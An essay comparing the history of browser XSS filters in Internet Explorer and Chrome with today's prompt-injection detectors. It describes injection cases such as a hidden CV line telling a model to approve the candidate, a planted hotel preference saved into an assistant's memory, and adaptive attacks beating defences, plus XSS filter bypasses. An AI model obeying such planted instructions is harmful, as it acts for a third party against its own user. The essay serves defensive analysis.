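# Why browser XSS filters failed, and what that says about prompt-injection detectors

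## Script injection, prompt injection and the filters built to catch them

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is an attack that makes a website deliver the attacker's script to a visitor's browser, which runs it with the site's privileges. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In both attacks, software acts on content that it should only display or read. Software companies responded to both by building components that inspect incoming content for attacks. The XSS filter was a browser feature that looked for injected script in a page and stopped it. A prompt-injection detector is a model or rule set that labels a text as an injection or as harmless.

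Edge, Chrome and Safari have since dropped their XSS filters, and Firefox never had one. Microsoft removed Edge's in 2018 after its developers concluded, according to text/plain's *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018), that it "had long been on the wrong side of the cost/benefit equation". Google removed Chrome's in 2019. Can I use's *HTTP header*, a table of browser support, lists 15.3 as the last version of Safari to support the setting that controlled the filter. AI companies are now putting prompt-injection detectors in front of their assistants. Can these detectors be more than one layer of defence, especially against instructions that sit in storage until an assistant reads them?

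Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection in September 2022, compared it with XSS four days later. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he said he knew how to beat XSS but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. Browser filters were never what beat XSS, though, and the way the attack works explains why.

### How a script gets into somebody else's page

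MITRE's *CWE-79*, the entry on XSS in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, opens its examples with a page that takes the visitor's name from the web address and prints it after the word "Welcome". If the address contains a short script in place of the name, the page that comes back opens a pop-up box. An attacker can e-mail such an address as a link, and the script then runs in the browser of anyone who clicks it. Instead of a pop-up, the script could draw a false login form on a page whose address belongs to a site the visitor trusts. Browsers normally keep one site's scripts away from another site's data, a rule known as the same-origin policy. XSS bypasses this rule because the script arrives from the trusted site.

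The welcome page is an example of reflected XSS, in which the site echoes back a script contained in the visitor's own request. In stored XSS, the site saves the script and later serves it to other visitors. MITRE illustrates this with two pages of one application. One is a sign-up form that accepts a new user's full name and removes anything that could attack the database. The other lists the users who are currently logged in. The form's check only guards against database attacks, so a "name" containing web-page code passes it, and the code then runs in the browser of everyone who opens the list. MITRE notes that this may happen minutes, hours or days after the name is saved.

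In 2005, the security researcher Amit Klein described another form, DOM-based XSS, in which a page's own JavaScript handles untrusted text unsafely inside the browser. (The DOM is the browser's working model of the page, which scripts can rewrite.) *Types of XSS*, published by the web-security foundation OWASP, explains that the page the server sent does not change, and that the hostile text may never leave the visitor's machine. It adds that the three categories overlap. A DOM-based attack can also be stored or reflected, because those two terms describe where the text came from, while "DOM-based" describes where the programming mistake is.

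A browser can check for reflected XSS by comparing the request it sent with the response it received. A script that appears in both is suspect, and Chrome's filter worked on this principle. The comparison doesn't work for stored XSS, because the hostile script reached the site earlier in someone else's request. The current visitor's request contains nothing that matches, and the script arrives mixed in with the site's legitimate ones. With DOM-based XSS, the response itself may be clean. Chromium's *XSS Auditor*, the page on Chrome's filter from the open-source project behind the browser, puts stored and DOM-based attacks out of scope. MDN's *X-XSS-Protection header*, a reference page for web developers, describes the filters in Internet Explorer, Chrome and Safari as protection against reflected XSS. Even a filter that made no mistakes would therefore have left much of the XSS problem unaddressed.

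### Prompt injection, direct, indirect and stored

The original example of prompt injection was a translation service built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. In 2022 developers built such services by writing an instruction ("translate this into French") and pasting the customer's text after it. Riley Goodside showed that if the pasted text contained an instruction to print a joke phrase instead of translating, the model did so. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes a database command.

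Goodside's trick was a direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads while working, such as a web page or an e-mail. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Text on the page that was invisible to the user still steered the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a hypothetical recruiting tool that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

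In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the system's own user (NIST, 2025). NIST, the US standards institute, counts both direct and indirect attacks as prompt injection, while OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by a third party and likens them to phishing. Anyone comparing published success rates therefore has to check which kind each test contained.

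An indirect injection becomes a stored injection when it sits in a mailbox, record or memory and an assistant reads it later. A malicious e-mail is stored as soon as it arrives. Many assistants now also keep notes on their users' preferences and projects between conversations, and an injection takes more steps to work through this memory. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four stages: the text enters the system, some of its influence survives in saved state, a later session loads that state, and the loaded text changes what the assistant does. Suppose an assistant reads a travel page on which somebody has planted advice to always list one hotel chain first. If the assistant saves this as the user's preference, it can affect a booking a month after the user closed the page.

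By then the wording may also have changed. Xie and colleagues stress that the saved version can be a summary of the original, so a scan of the memory may examine text the attacker never wrote. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes the same hazard, in which the agent keeps an outsider's instruction as a rule and applies it after the original content is gone. As with the sign-up form, a check at the point of entry can correctly pass a text as harmless there, and the text can still cause harm later.

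*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary indirect injection to reflected XSS, because it acts during the task that retrieves it, and an injection saved in an agent's memory to stored XSS. The comparison describes timing well, but it makes ordinary injections seem easier to detect than they are. A browser filter could look for reflected XSS by matching the script in the response against the copy in the request. A detector that scans a web page for an assistant has only one copy of the injection and nothing to match it against. In that respect, every indirect injection is like stored XSS, which browser filters did not try to catch.

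### Four ways to respond

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words, tags or patterns used to block content known to be bad. MITRE advises developers not to rely on one alone, since it is likely to miss at least one dangerous input. Its catalogue includes products that removed the standard script tag but remained open to XSS by other means. MITRE does consider blocklists useful for spotting possible attacks and rejecting plainly malformed input. They are even less likely to work for language models. David C warns against anything resembling a blocklist because there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction.

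An allowlist admits only input that is known to be good. If a form asks for a colour, the program accepts the colours on its list and rejects "boat", even though the word contains only harmless letters. This is strong protection where there are few acceptable answers, but it fails for free text. MITRE gives the example of the heart that people type in chat, "<3", which begins with the same character that opens a tag in a web page. Forbidding that character would block the hearts, as well as inequalities that use it on a mathematics forum. Sanitization, which removes or alters the dangerous parts of untrusted content before use, has the same problem.

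Encoding can prevent script injection without any need to judge whether the author meant harm. Before the site puts untrusted text into a page, it replaces each special character with a code that browsers display as that character and never treat as markup. A heart still appears as a heart, and a script appears as text instead of running. MITRE calls proper encoding and quoting the most effective solution for preventing XSS, and OWASP recommends it as the easiest and strongest defence in most cases where the server builds the page. Developers must apply it carefully, because text inside a link needs a different encoding from text in a paragraph. Language models have no equivalent, because they take in instructions and data as one stream of text.

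The remaining response, which does not depend on recognising attacks, is to assume that some will succeed and limit what they can do. A website can mark its login cookie, the token that keeps a visitor signed in, as unreadable to scripts, which makes it harder for an injected script to steal. OpenAI suggests using its browsing agent logged out when a task does not need the user's accounts.

Prompt-injection detectors are a kind of blocklist, though not all of them are literal lists. A model trained on examples of attacks can flag wordings it wasn't trained on, which a list of phrases cannot do. How far this ability extends has to be measured.

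### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector produces a false positive when it flags harmless content as an attack, and a false negative when it passes an attack as harmless. Most detectors give each text a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a text counts as an attack. The counts below are invented, and describe an assistant that receives 10,000 messages, 100 of which carry an injection.

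| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed (false negatives) | Harmless messages flagged (false positives) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 990 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 cuts missed attacks from 40 to 3 but raises false alarms from 10 to 990. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error as long as some attacks score lower than some harmless messages. At 0.5, the detector wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages, but more than half of its alarms are false because harmless messages outnumber attacks by 99 to 1. If only one message in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine, and people tend to switch off alarms that are usually false.

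According to MDN, false positives in browser XSS filters could also create XSS vulnerabilities in otherwise safe sites, because wrongly removing one of a site's own scripts could change how the rest of the page behaved.

The bottom row still has a low miss rate, three in a hundred, but that rate is for a fixed batch of attacks, and an attacker can keep trying. If each new wording had an independent 3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 wordings did would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better. Willison made the point that if a protection works 99% of the time, someone will find the exploit that gets past it.

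### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test runs a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that static tests make a defence look far stronger than it is, because the listed attacks predate the defence and were not designed to beat it. The paper instead uses adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the particular defence. The attacker, which may be a search program, a second model in training or a human being, repeatedly proposes a text, observes the result and uses it to choose the next one. The paper also assumes, as is standard in security research, that the attacker knows how the defence is designed and has plenty of computing power.

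Nasr and colleagues tested one defence that marks off parts of the prompt so that the model can distinguish trusted text from untrusted, and another that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Neither is a detector. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted injections, its own fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 95% of the time.

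Those figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. If testers make 50 attempts at each of 20 scenarios and succeed exactly once in each, the rate is 2% of attempts but 100% of scenarios. Gadgil and colleagues report the share of trials in which the agent performs the attacker's action. An attack success rate also differs from a detector's false-negative rate, since the assistant may ignore an injection that the detector let through.

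Whether a small failure rate is tolerable depends on what the control is for. A security boundary is meant to hold against every attacker, not just to make attacks rarer or harder. Microsoft's policy on which Windows flaws it will repair describes a boundary as providing a logical separation. By this standard, a reliable way past a boundary is a security flaw that the vendor should fix. Chromium logged ways past Chrome's XSS filter as functional issues and expressly did not consider them security bugs, so the filter's own maintainers did not hold it to that standard.

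Detectors have a similarly modest role in current guidance on prompt injection. OpenAI lists automated scanning and blocking alongside model training, sandboxing (running the agent where it can do little damage) and asking the user for confirmation. NIST treats detection by language models as a supplement within a layered defence. It adds that these detectors can be attacked too, and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

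## Internet Explorer's XSS Filter, 2008–2018

The first XSS filter to run inside a browser was part of NoScript, a third-party Firefox add-on by the Italian developer Giorgio Maone. Since 2005, NoScript had blocked scripts on every site its user had not marked as trusted, but attackers could get around this by using XSS on a trusted site. *Hardening the Web with NoScript* (Maone, 2009) describes the filter released in March 2007 to address this. Whenever one site sent the browser to another, NoScript searched the outgoing request for fragments of web-page code or JavaScript. It removed any it found before sending the request, so the receiving site could not echo them back.

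The early versions relied on pattern matching alone and, by Maone's account, had a moderately high false-positive rate. Later ones passed suspicious text to Firefox's JavaScript interpreter to check whether it was valid script, which Maone says brought the rate close to zero. A few legitimate requests do contain code, and for those NoScript displayed a warning and let the user resend the original.

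People who install a security add-on will put up with some inconvenience, but Microsoft wanted a filter for everybody who used Internet Explorer, then by far the most popular browser. Robert Hansen, a security researcher who helped with the project, welcomed the decision to turn the filter on by default. In *XSSFilter in Internet Explorer 8.0* (2008), he observed that asking consumers to install security plug-ins had never worked well.

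### From the request to the altered page

Microsoft announced the filter in July 2008 and released it with Internet Explorer 8 (IE8) the following March. Its creator, the engineer David Ross, explained the design in Microsoft's *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation* (2008). The filter had to leave harmless pages alone, withstand modified versions of the attacks it was built to block, and avoid slowing the browser down. The first requirement ruled out NoScript's method of changing requests, which Ross expected would leave corrupted data on websites' servers. It also ruled out blocking whole pages or asking users questions they couldn't answer.

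The filter Ross built worked in five steps:

1. It decided whether to check a page at all. It skipped images and other content that cannot run scripts, and it skipped navigation within a single site. It checked any move from one site to another, and any whose starting point it could not determine, such as a click on a saved favourite.
2. It decoded the requested address and any submitted form data, and compared them with a set of patterns. One pattern matched a script tag that loads a file. Such tags are ordinary in web pages, but a web address that contains one is suspicious.
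3. For each match, it built a signature, which is a new pattern describing that particular piece of text. Letters and digits stayed as they were, while most punctuation became a wildcard that could stand for up to ten characters of any kind. Servers often drop or translate characters when they echo text back, and an exact search would have missed the altered copy.
4. It searched the response for the signature. The search covered the raw text, before the browser had interpreted any of it. If step 3 produced no signature, the filter skipped the search, so most pages cost very little.
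5. Where a signature matched, it overwrote a chosen character with a "#". This spoiled the name of the tag, and the browser no longer treated what followed as a script. The rest of the page loaded normally, under a bar telling the user about the change.

A suspicious request therefore triggered the filter only if the suspicious text also appeared in the response. Ross credited this check for the filter's reliability, but Maone predicted in The Register's *Microsoft's IE 8 puts giant web hole on notice* (2008) that the filter would miss attacks that the site did not fully echo back. He called it "security theater" to deploy a feature with a known workaround. Maone had a competing product, but the gap he described was real. In the same article, Dave Aitel of the firm Immunity Security defended the design, arguing that comparing request and response lets a browser make an informed decision.

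### Modest claims and one immodest one

Ross wrote that the filter could not stop every XSS attack but could "win some critical battles decisively". Hansen called it "certainly not a panacea" and told developers to keep following good programming practice, though he expected it to protect users from the vast majority of real XSS attacks.

Amit Klein, who had first described DOM-based XSS, reviewed the design for Microsoft without access to the filter. He refined his understanding of it by questioning Ross and proposing attacks. In *Ruminations on Microsoft's IE8 XSS Filter*, Klein (2008) concluded that it would make XSS drastically harder to exploit, because an attacker would now need a hole in a website that matched a hole in the filter. He thought this unlikely. That reasoning works best if the attacker picks an attack without knowing about the filter. An attacker who has a copy of the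 browser can look for a hole in the filter first, and then for websites that fit it.

Klein also worried that less technical people would assume from the name "XSS Filter" that it handled every type of XSS. Something similar happened within Microsoft. Russ McRee, who worked on attacks against the company's online services, described the filter as defence in depth, meaning one layer among several. But McRee also calculated, in *Statistical Validation of the IE8 XSS Filter*, that it would deter 70% of the possible threats to its users. The figure came from a report by the security firm WhiteHat, in which 70% of all website vulnerabilities were XSS. Using it as the proportion of threats deterred assumes that the filter caught every XSS attack, including the stored and DOM-based ones it did not check for.

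### Gaps left open to avoid false positives

Ross published the filter's known limitations along with its design. The filter did not catch text injected into the middle of one of the site's own scripts, or attacks carried in certain request headers, such as the one that identifies the page the visitor came from. An attacker could also defeat the filter if a site echoed a visitor's text at several nearby points. Ross granted that all these weaknesses occurred on real websites, but distinguished them from a general bypass, which would work almost anywhere. Ross wrote that Microsoft would keep improving the filter but would not compromise compatibility with websites to do it.

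The most consequential concession was the rule in step 1 that exempted navigation within a site. *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (Bates, Barth and Jackson, 2010) attributes this rule to the filter's crude patterns, which flagged script tags even where the browser would only display them, such as inside a text box. Checking every click within a site would have produced too many false positives, so Microsoft exempted those clicks. An attacker could then inject a link instead of a script. When the visitor clicked the link, the second request appeared to come from the site itself, so the filter let it through. The attack now needed a click, but it used the same flaw in the website.

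General bypasses also appeared, starting with the test versions. Microsoft's *XSS Filter Improvements in IE8 RC1* (2009) credits outside researchers with most of the discoveries. Yosuke Hasegawa and the group 80sec found that, on computers set to Chinese and some other languages, the filter could read two bytes as one character and miss the bracket that opens a tag. Microsoft responded by making the filter read its input one byte at a time. Ronald van den Heetkamp pointed out that many sites written in PHP strip backslashes from text before displaying it, so the text on the page no longer matched the signature. For these sites, Microsoft generated extra signatures that allowed for the missing backslashes. Klein and Gareth Heyes contributed further cases, which Microsoft also addressed. The Register's *Microsoft fortifies IE8 against new XSS exploits* (2009) predicted that this work might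 never end.

### Two readings of the same page

In both Hasegawa's bug and van den Heetkamp's, the filter interpreted the text differently from the software that would eventually use it. Bates and colleagues argued that this was the central problem with all such filters, and that bugs of this kind were symptoms of a design error. They examined IE8's filter, NoScript's, and noXSS, another Firefox add-on.

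A browser decodes a response's bytes into characters, groups the characters into tags and text, and assembles these into a tree before it determines which parts are scripts. A filter that inspects the raw response has to predict which parts the browser will treat as scripts. It can do so quickly with rough patterns, as IE8 did, or more accurately by imitating the browser. A full imitation would double the time spent interpreting each page, and it would still miss text that scripts add to the page unless the filter ran the scripts too.

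Wherever the prediction and the browser disagree, an attacker can write something that the filter takes for harmless text and the browser runs as a script. Bates and colleagues found such a disagreement in each of the filters:

| Filter | How it judged what was script | Where it differed from the browser | Slowdown in loading pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE8 | Rough patterns | Did not decode an old character encoding that the browser accepted | None measurable |
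| NoScript | Rough patterns | Overlooked one of the ways to separate the parts of a tag | Not reported |
| noXSS | Closer imitation, with a full JavaScript parser | Did not decode certain links as the browser would | 14% |

The IE8 failure was the most serious. It involved UTF-7, an encoding that can write the special characters of web code using ordinary letters and digits, so that a script tag contains nothing for the filter's patterns to match. Attackers could make Internet Explorer use UTF-7 on any page that did not declare an encoding, so the filter was ineffective on all such pages. Ross had mentioned in 2008 that the filter made no special provision for such encodings because Microsoft planned to restrict their use by other means. In November 2009 he wrote, in a post listed on Microsoft's *Web security and beyond*, that the project had left him with a healthy fear of legacy character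 sets.

In a footnote, Bates and colleagues say they later realised that their attack on NoScript worked only on links within the same site, which makes that result weaker than it first looked. They were also promoting their own filter, which inspected the page after the browser had interpreted it and which Google had adopted for Chrome. They did not measure how many real attacks got past the three filters. Still, one working bypass is enough to show that an attacker who studies a filter can beat it, and their bypass for IE8 worked on a whole class of websites.

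This is also why they judged a filter mainly by the vulnerabilities it covers and much less by the attacks it covers. A filter covers a vulnerability if it is designed to stop every way of exploiting it. If the filter stops only the published examples, an attacker can rewrite one until it gets through, so the website is no safer against anyone willing to make the effort.

### Holes in sites that had none

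Before step 5, a failing filter could at worst leave an attack unblocked. In step 5, the filter edited other people's web pages based on a guess, so it could also cause harm.

In 2008, Klein noticed that attackers could use the filter to disable a site's own scripts. The filter treated any text that appeared in both the request and the response as evidence of an attack. If an attacker copied one of the site's scripts into a link and somebody followed it, the filter would find the script in both places and disable it. Klein said that this made him "a bit uncomfortable". Ross replied that Internet Explorer already let one site switch off scripts in another site's page by displaying the page in a restricted frame, and Klein accepted that the danger was not new.

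Bates and colleagues showed that a false positive could have serious consequences. Facebook then displayed small applications by outside developers, and used a style sheet (the code that controls a page's layout) to keep each one inside its own rectangle. Because Internet Explorer allowed style sheets to contain scripts, the filter treated them as possible attacks. An attacker could induce a false positive that made the filter break Facebook's style sheet, releasing a malicious application from its rectangle. The application could then draw a convincing fake login page at Facebook's real address, even though Facebook had no XSS vulnerability.

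The same trick disabled scripts that sites used against clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a site's page beneath a decoy so that visitors press buttons they cannot see. This mattered less because many of those scripts were badly written and attackers had other ways around them.

David Lindsay and Eduardo Vela Nava found that the filter could even make a safe website vulnerable. Websites often place a visitor's text between quotation marks inside a tag, as when a search box still shows the last query. Proper encoding keeps that text as harmless data, but the filter's own edit could change how the browser read the surrounding code, so that the quoted text ran as a script. The public record of the flaw, Vulners' *CVE-2009-4074*, describes attacks on sites with "no inherent XSS vulnerabilities".

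In the 2008 design paper, Ross had already warned against overwriting quotation marks, because an attacker could use the change to trigger a script that would otherwise not have run. In Microsoft's *Creating XSS*, written two years after the discovery, Ross described the bug as a similar but less obvious problem.

Microsoft issued a fix in January 2010, about ten months after releasing the browser. Lindsay and Vela Nava presented their work at Black Hat's conference in Barcelona that April. According to the talk's abstract (Black Hat, 2010), the flaw had exposed almost every major website to XSS in the affected versions of IE8. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers reveal Internet Explorer 8 XSS filtering flaw* named Google, Wikipedia, Twitter and Microsoft's Bing among them.

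The talk also covered a related attack that Microsoft had not yet fully fixed. In *Guidance on Internet Explorer XSS Filter*, Ross promised an update for June and said that real-world examples of this second problem had been hard to find. Ross maintained that the benefits of a filter outweighed the risks "in most cases". But Google, YouTube and Blogger had their own defences against XSS, and Bates and colleagues report that all three sites had already instructed browsers to turn the IE8 filter off.

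Sites could later instruct the browser to block the whole page, instead of editing it, when the filter detected an attack. Microsoft could also apply blocking to individual patterns whose edits turned out to be unsafe. Blocking avoided the risks of editing, but Microsoft had originally rejected it as too disruptive. It also let attackers work out what another site's page contained, a problem that later affected Chrome's filter too.

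### Removal from Edge

Microsoft kept the filter in Edge, Internet Explorer's successor, and removed it in the October 2018 Windows update. Eric Lawrence, who had worked on both browsers, explained why on his blog, text/plain.

One problem was processing time. The filter built new signatures for each suspicious request and searched the raw text of the response for them, which took several seconds in the worst cases. Bates and colleagues measured no slowdown from the IE8 filter, but they used a standard page-loading benchmark, and ordinary pages seldom produced a signature to search for. The slow cases were rare, but Microsoft's engineers had to keep adjusting the filter to contain them.

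A new version of Internet Explorer also took at least a few months to reach users, while attackers could test an attack against the filter in private and release it once it worked. Any bypass stayed usable until the update arrived. All this effort went into only one of the four kinds of XSS that Lawrence counts.

A bug prompted the filter's removal. In April 2018 Microsoft rebuilt the way Edge downloads pages and accidentally reversed the filter's test for whether a navigation crossed from one site to another. The filter began checking navigation within sites, which Ross had exempted to avoid false positives, and stopped checking navigation between sites. While working through the many bug reports that followed, the team weighed the filter's drawbacks against its benefits and decided to remove it.

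Lawrence gives no figures for how many attacks the filter had stopped, so the judgement about its benefits rests on the team's experience. That judgement also applied to 2018, when websites could use Content Security Policy, which tells the browser which scripts a page may run. Websites did not yet have it when Ross proposed the filter. Lawrence advised sites worried about XSS to use it instead of the filter, together with login cookies that scripts cannot read and server software designed to prevent injection.

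## Chrome's XSS Auditor, 2010–2019

Bates, Barth and Jackson believed that a browser filter could work if it no longer had to predict how the browser would read a page. They built one, the XSS Auditor, into WebKit, the open-source engine that Safari and Chrome then used to display pages. Google turned it on by default in Chrome 4, released in January 2010. Chrome's developers said in a blog post about the new feature, quoted in Invicti's *Goodbye XSS Auditor*, that they already knew of a few ways to bypass it.

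### A check just before the script runs

Internet Explorer's filter searched the raw text of a response, but the Auditor let the browser parse the response first and then examined each script before the JavaScript engine ran it. Attackers could therefore no longer hide a script in an encoding that the browser understood and the filter did not.

Bates and colleagues placed checks wherever a page can start a script. The checks covered code written into the page, code attached to events such as clicks, links that contain code, and script files or plug-ins loaded from elsewhere. At each point, the Auditor looked for the same code in the request that had fetched the page. If it found a match, it withheld the code from the engine and let the rest of the page load. The Auditor never rewrote the page's text, so it could not turn harmless text into a script, as the IE8 filter's edits had.

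The new position also reduced false positives. A script tag displayed inside a text box never reached the JavaScript engine, so the Auditor did not flag it. The Auditor could therefore check navigation within a site, which Internet Explorer's filter skipped, and an attacker gained nothing by injecting a link and waiting for a click. Bates and colleagues measured no slowdown on standard benchmarks. According to Chromium, the Auditor added almost no overhead for most pages, because it did no work unless the request contained one of four punctuation characters assumed to be necessary for an attack.

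The Auditor still relied on guesses about what the website's server had done with the visitor's text. It decoded the request roughly as a server would, and ignored characters that common server software adds or changes. An injected script could also run on into text already on the page, and the complete script would then appear nowhere in the request. To handle this, the designers chose to search for only the script's first seven characters, on the hypothesis that nobody could fit an attack into fewer. The version in Chrome 4 did not yet do this.

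### What the designers measured

To estimate how many real vulnerabilities the Auditor covered, Bates and colleagues picked 330 entries at random from xssed.com, a public list of XSS holes in websites. They discarded 76 whose pages no longer responded, 87 that the sites had fixed and 22 that were not XSS at all. The remaining 145 were all live reflected XSS holes.

The researchers examined each vulnerability to determine whether their filter was designed to stop every way of exploiting it, but they did not test the filter by running attacks on the sites. The design covered 96.5% of the vulnerabilities. In the other 3.5%, the site inserted the visitor's text into the middle of one of its own scripts, where the Auditor could not separate the two. A report on WebKit Bugzilla later demonstrated an attack through this gap.

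The 96.5% therefore measures intended coverage, without accounting for mistakes in the design or the code. Bates and colleagues pointed out that their sample over-represented holes that automated scanners find easily and holes that site owners had neglected. They also wrote that they had "low assurance" that the filter had no false negatives. They had invited outside researchers to look for some, and the researchers had found one. The team expected more, but thought these would be programming errors that Google could fix through Chrome's automatic updates.

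The designers looked for false positives by releasing the filter in test versions of the browsers and waiting for complaints. An early version broke Facebook's chat feature, which loaded a script from an address contained in the request. On most sites this would be a serious vulnerability, but Facebook's server checked that the address belonged to Facebook. The browser could not detect that check. The designers fixed the problem by no longer covering vulnerabilities in which a site puts a visitor's text directly into the address of a script. None of the 145 vulnerabilities in their survey was of this type, so the change did not affect their survey results, but it meant the filter would not block attacks that used one.

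Bates and colleagues recommended that every browser include an XSS filter, calling such filters "an important second line of defense", but warned web developers not to make one their primary protection. In a bug report a year later, Barth (2011), in *[meta] XSSAuditor should have fewer false negatives*, wrote that the Auditor had very few false positives but a number of false negatives, which cancelled some of its benefit. WebKit's developers eventually closed the report as one they would not fix.

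### Scripts that arrive from storage

The Auditor was not designed to catch stored XSS, because a later visitor's request contains no copy of the script to compare with the page. The xssed.com sample happened to include no stored XSS, so the 96.5% figure does not cover it.

One user's complaint shows how little the filter could do here. The user ran a personal wiki whose authors could include JavaScript in their pages. When an author saved a page, the server immediately sent it back for display, so the Auditor saw the same script in the request and the response and blocked it. The user reported this as a false positive, but Bates and colleagues found that the wiki was vulnerable, because another website could make an author's browser submit the editing form without the author's knowledge.

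The alarm was correct, but it protected only the person whose browser had sent the script. The wiki had already saved the page, so everyone who opened it afterwards received the script with no warning from the Auditor.

### A test on 1,602 real vulnerabilities

DOM-based XSS was also outside the filter's declared scope, but it had become common by 2014. *Precise client-side protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting* (Stock, Lekies and colleagues, 2014) tested how well the Auditor protected against it anyway. The researchers had modified Chromium to track attacker-controlled text, character by character, through a page's scripts, and used it to find 1,602 DOM-based vulnerabilities on 958 real domains.

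The modified browser also recorded exactly where the attacker's text entered each page's code. The researchers wrote a program that used this information and their knowledge of the Auditor's source code to tailor an attack to each vulnerability. The program bypassed the filter on 73% of the vulnerabilities and 81% of the vulnerable domains.

Some of these attacks used routes that the Auditor did not check. It sat between the part of the browser that interprets tags and the JavaScript engine, so it missed text that a page's own script passed straight to the engine. Scripts can also insert new fragments into a page that has already loaded. Earlier versions of the Auditor checked these fragments, but Google switched the check off after finding that it slowed down pages that used many of them. In other cases the attacker's text came from outside the current request, such as from a message sent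 by another browser window or from data that the page had saved in the browser on an earlier visit. The time-saving shortcut also failed on some carelessly written pages, where an attack needs none of the four punctuation characters.

Other attacks succeeded even though the Auditor checked them, because its text comparison found no match. An attacker could supply part of a dangerous piece of code and let the page supply the rest, so the finished code never appeared in the request. If the page used two pieces of the visitor's text, the attacker could divide the script between them. The designers had left such divided attacks out of the Auditor's scope from the start, but Stock and colleagues had found in earlier work that a dangerous operation in a page's script used, on average, three pieces of text that an attacker might control. Some sites also changed the visitor's text before using it,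 and a single unexpected change could prevent a match. The researchers found 13 ways to defeat the comparison, even though bug hunters had been examining the Auditor for years.

The 73% applies to DOM-based XSS, whereas the Auditor was designed to stop reflected XSS. Stock and colleagues acknowledged this and still considered the filter valuable against attacks that pass through the server. In a companion paper, *A tale of the weaknesses of current client-side XSS filtering*, Lekies, Stock and Johns counted 17 flaws and wrote that most of the types of bypass would also work against reflected XSS, though they did not measure how often. They thought some of the flaws were fixable, while others followed from the decision to compare text or from the filter's position in the browser. Bates and colleagues had been more optimistic in 2010, when they predicted that the remaining holes would be programming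 errors.

Stock and colleagues also built a replacement for DOM-based XSS. Their modified browser tracked which characters an attacker could control and refused to let them become program instructions. It stopped every attack they had generated, including all those that beat the Auditor, which shows how much of the difficulty came from guessing at the source of text by comparison. It also interfered with some feature on 1.83% of the 10,000 popular sites they crawled, although about half of those sites had a real vulnerability in that feature. It slowed the browser by 7% to 17%, which they conceded might be too much for Chrome. The method could not replace the Auditor for reflected XSS, because a browser cannot track text through somebody else's server.

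### Guessing what another site's page contains

As with Internet Explorer's filter, an attacker could cause a false positive by copying some of a page's own code into the request. The Auditor could not tell such a copy from a real attack or a coincidence. Eric Lawrence pointed out in the discussion of the Auditor's removal that an attacker could learn something from its reaction.

Suppose a page contains a script with the user's ID number in it. The same-origin policy prevents an attacker's website from reading that page, but not from making the user's browser load it. The attacker can therefore load the page with a guess at the script, including the number, added to the address. If the guess is right, the Auditor finds a match and blocks the page; otherwise the page loads normally. The attacker can often tell from outside whether the page was blocked, and so whether the guess was right.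 For instance, browsers let one site count the frames in another site's page, and a blocked page has none.

As Lawrence explained on text/plain, even the best filter could create this leak on a site that had no XSS vulnerability. PortSwigger's *Abusing Chrome's XSS auditor to steal tokens* showed that the leak could reveal not just short numbers but a 32-character secret, of the kind sites use to check that a request comes from their own pages. Each character had 16 possible values, so guessing the whole secret at once would take up to 16³² attempts. But the Auditor would confirm a partial guess, so the attacker could find one character at a time, in roughly 32 × 16 = 512 attempts. The attack relied on a suggestion from Eduardo Vela Nava, who had earlier helped expose the flaw in the IE8 filter.

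Google patched that attack. According to Chromium, the leak worked only on pages that met certain conditions, and developers had closed most of the known ways to detect a blocked page. But they could not remove the underlying ambiguity, so any new way to detect a block would reopen the leak.

### From altering pages to blocking them, and back

At first the Auditor blocked only the matching script, unless a site asked for the whole page to be blocked. This let an attacker disable one of a site's own scripts, as Internet Explorer's filter had. Braun's *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack* describes a page that loads a security library and then runs a second script that depends on it. An attacker could embed this page in another site and add a copy of the library's script tag to the page's address. Chrome would then block the library and run the second script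 without it.

Frederik Braun and Mario Heiderich had described the problem in a 2013 paper. Bates and colleagues had acknowledged in 2010 that their filter, like Internet Explorer's, could disable scripts meant to prevent clickjacking. Braun's example shows that the same could happen to any script a site relied on for security.

In October 2016 the Google engineer Mike West proposed that Chrome block the whole page by default. *Intent to Ship* (West, 2016) described the setting that controlled such filters as "a pile of heuristics" that differed between browsers and that nobody had documented outside the source code. Google made the change in Chrome 57. Attackers could no longer remove one script and leave the others running, but every false positive now blocked the entire page. Blocking also made the guessing attack easier, because a blocked page is much easier to detect than a missing script.

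Google reversed the decision in 2019. PortSwigger's *Researcher demonstrates how filter-by-default can introduce further problems for user security* reports that the reversal followed new research on leaks through blocked pages, and that a researcher known as terjanq then found a way to exploit the restored behaviour during a hacking competition, again by disabling selected scripts. Braun concluded that the filter did more harm than good and that Google should remove it completely.

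### Five reasons and a survey

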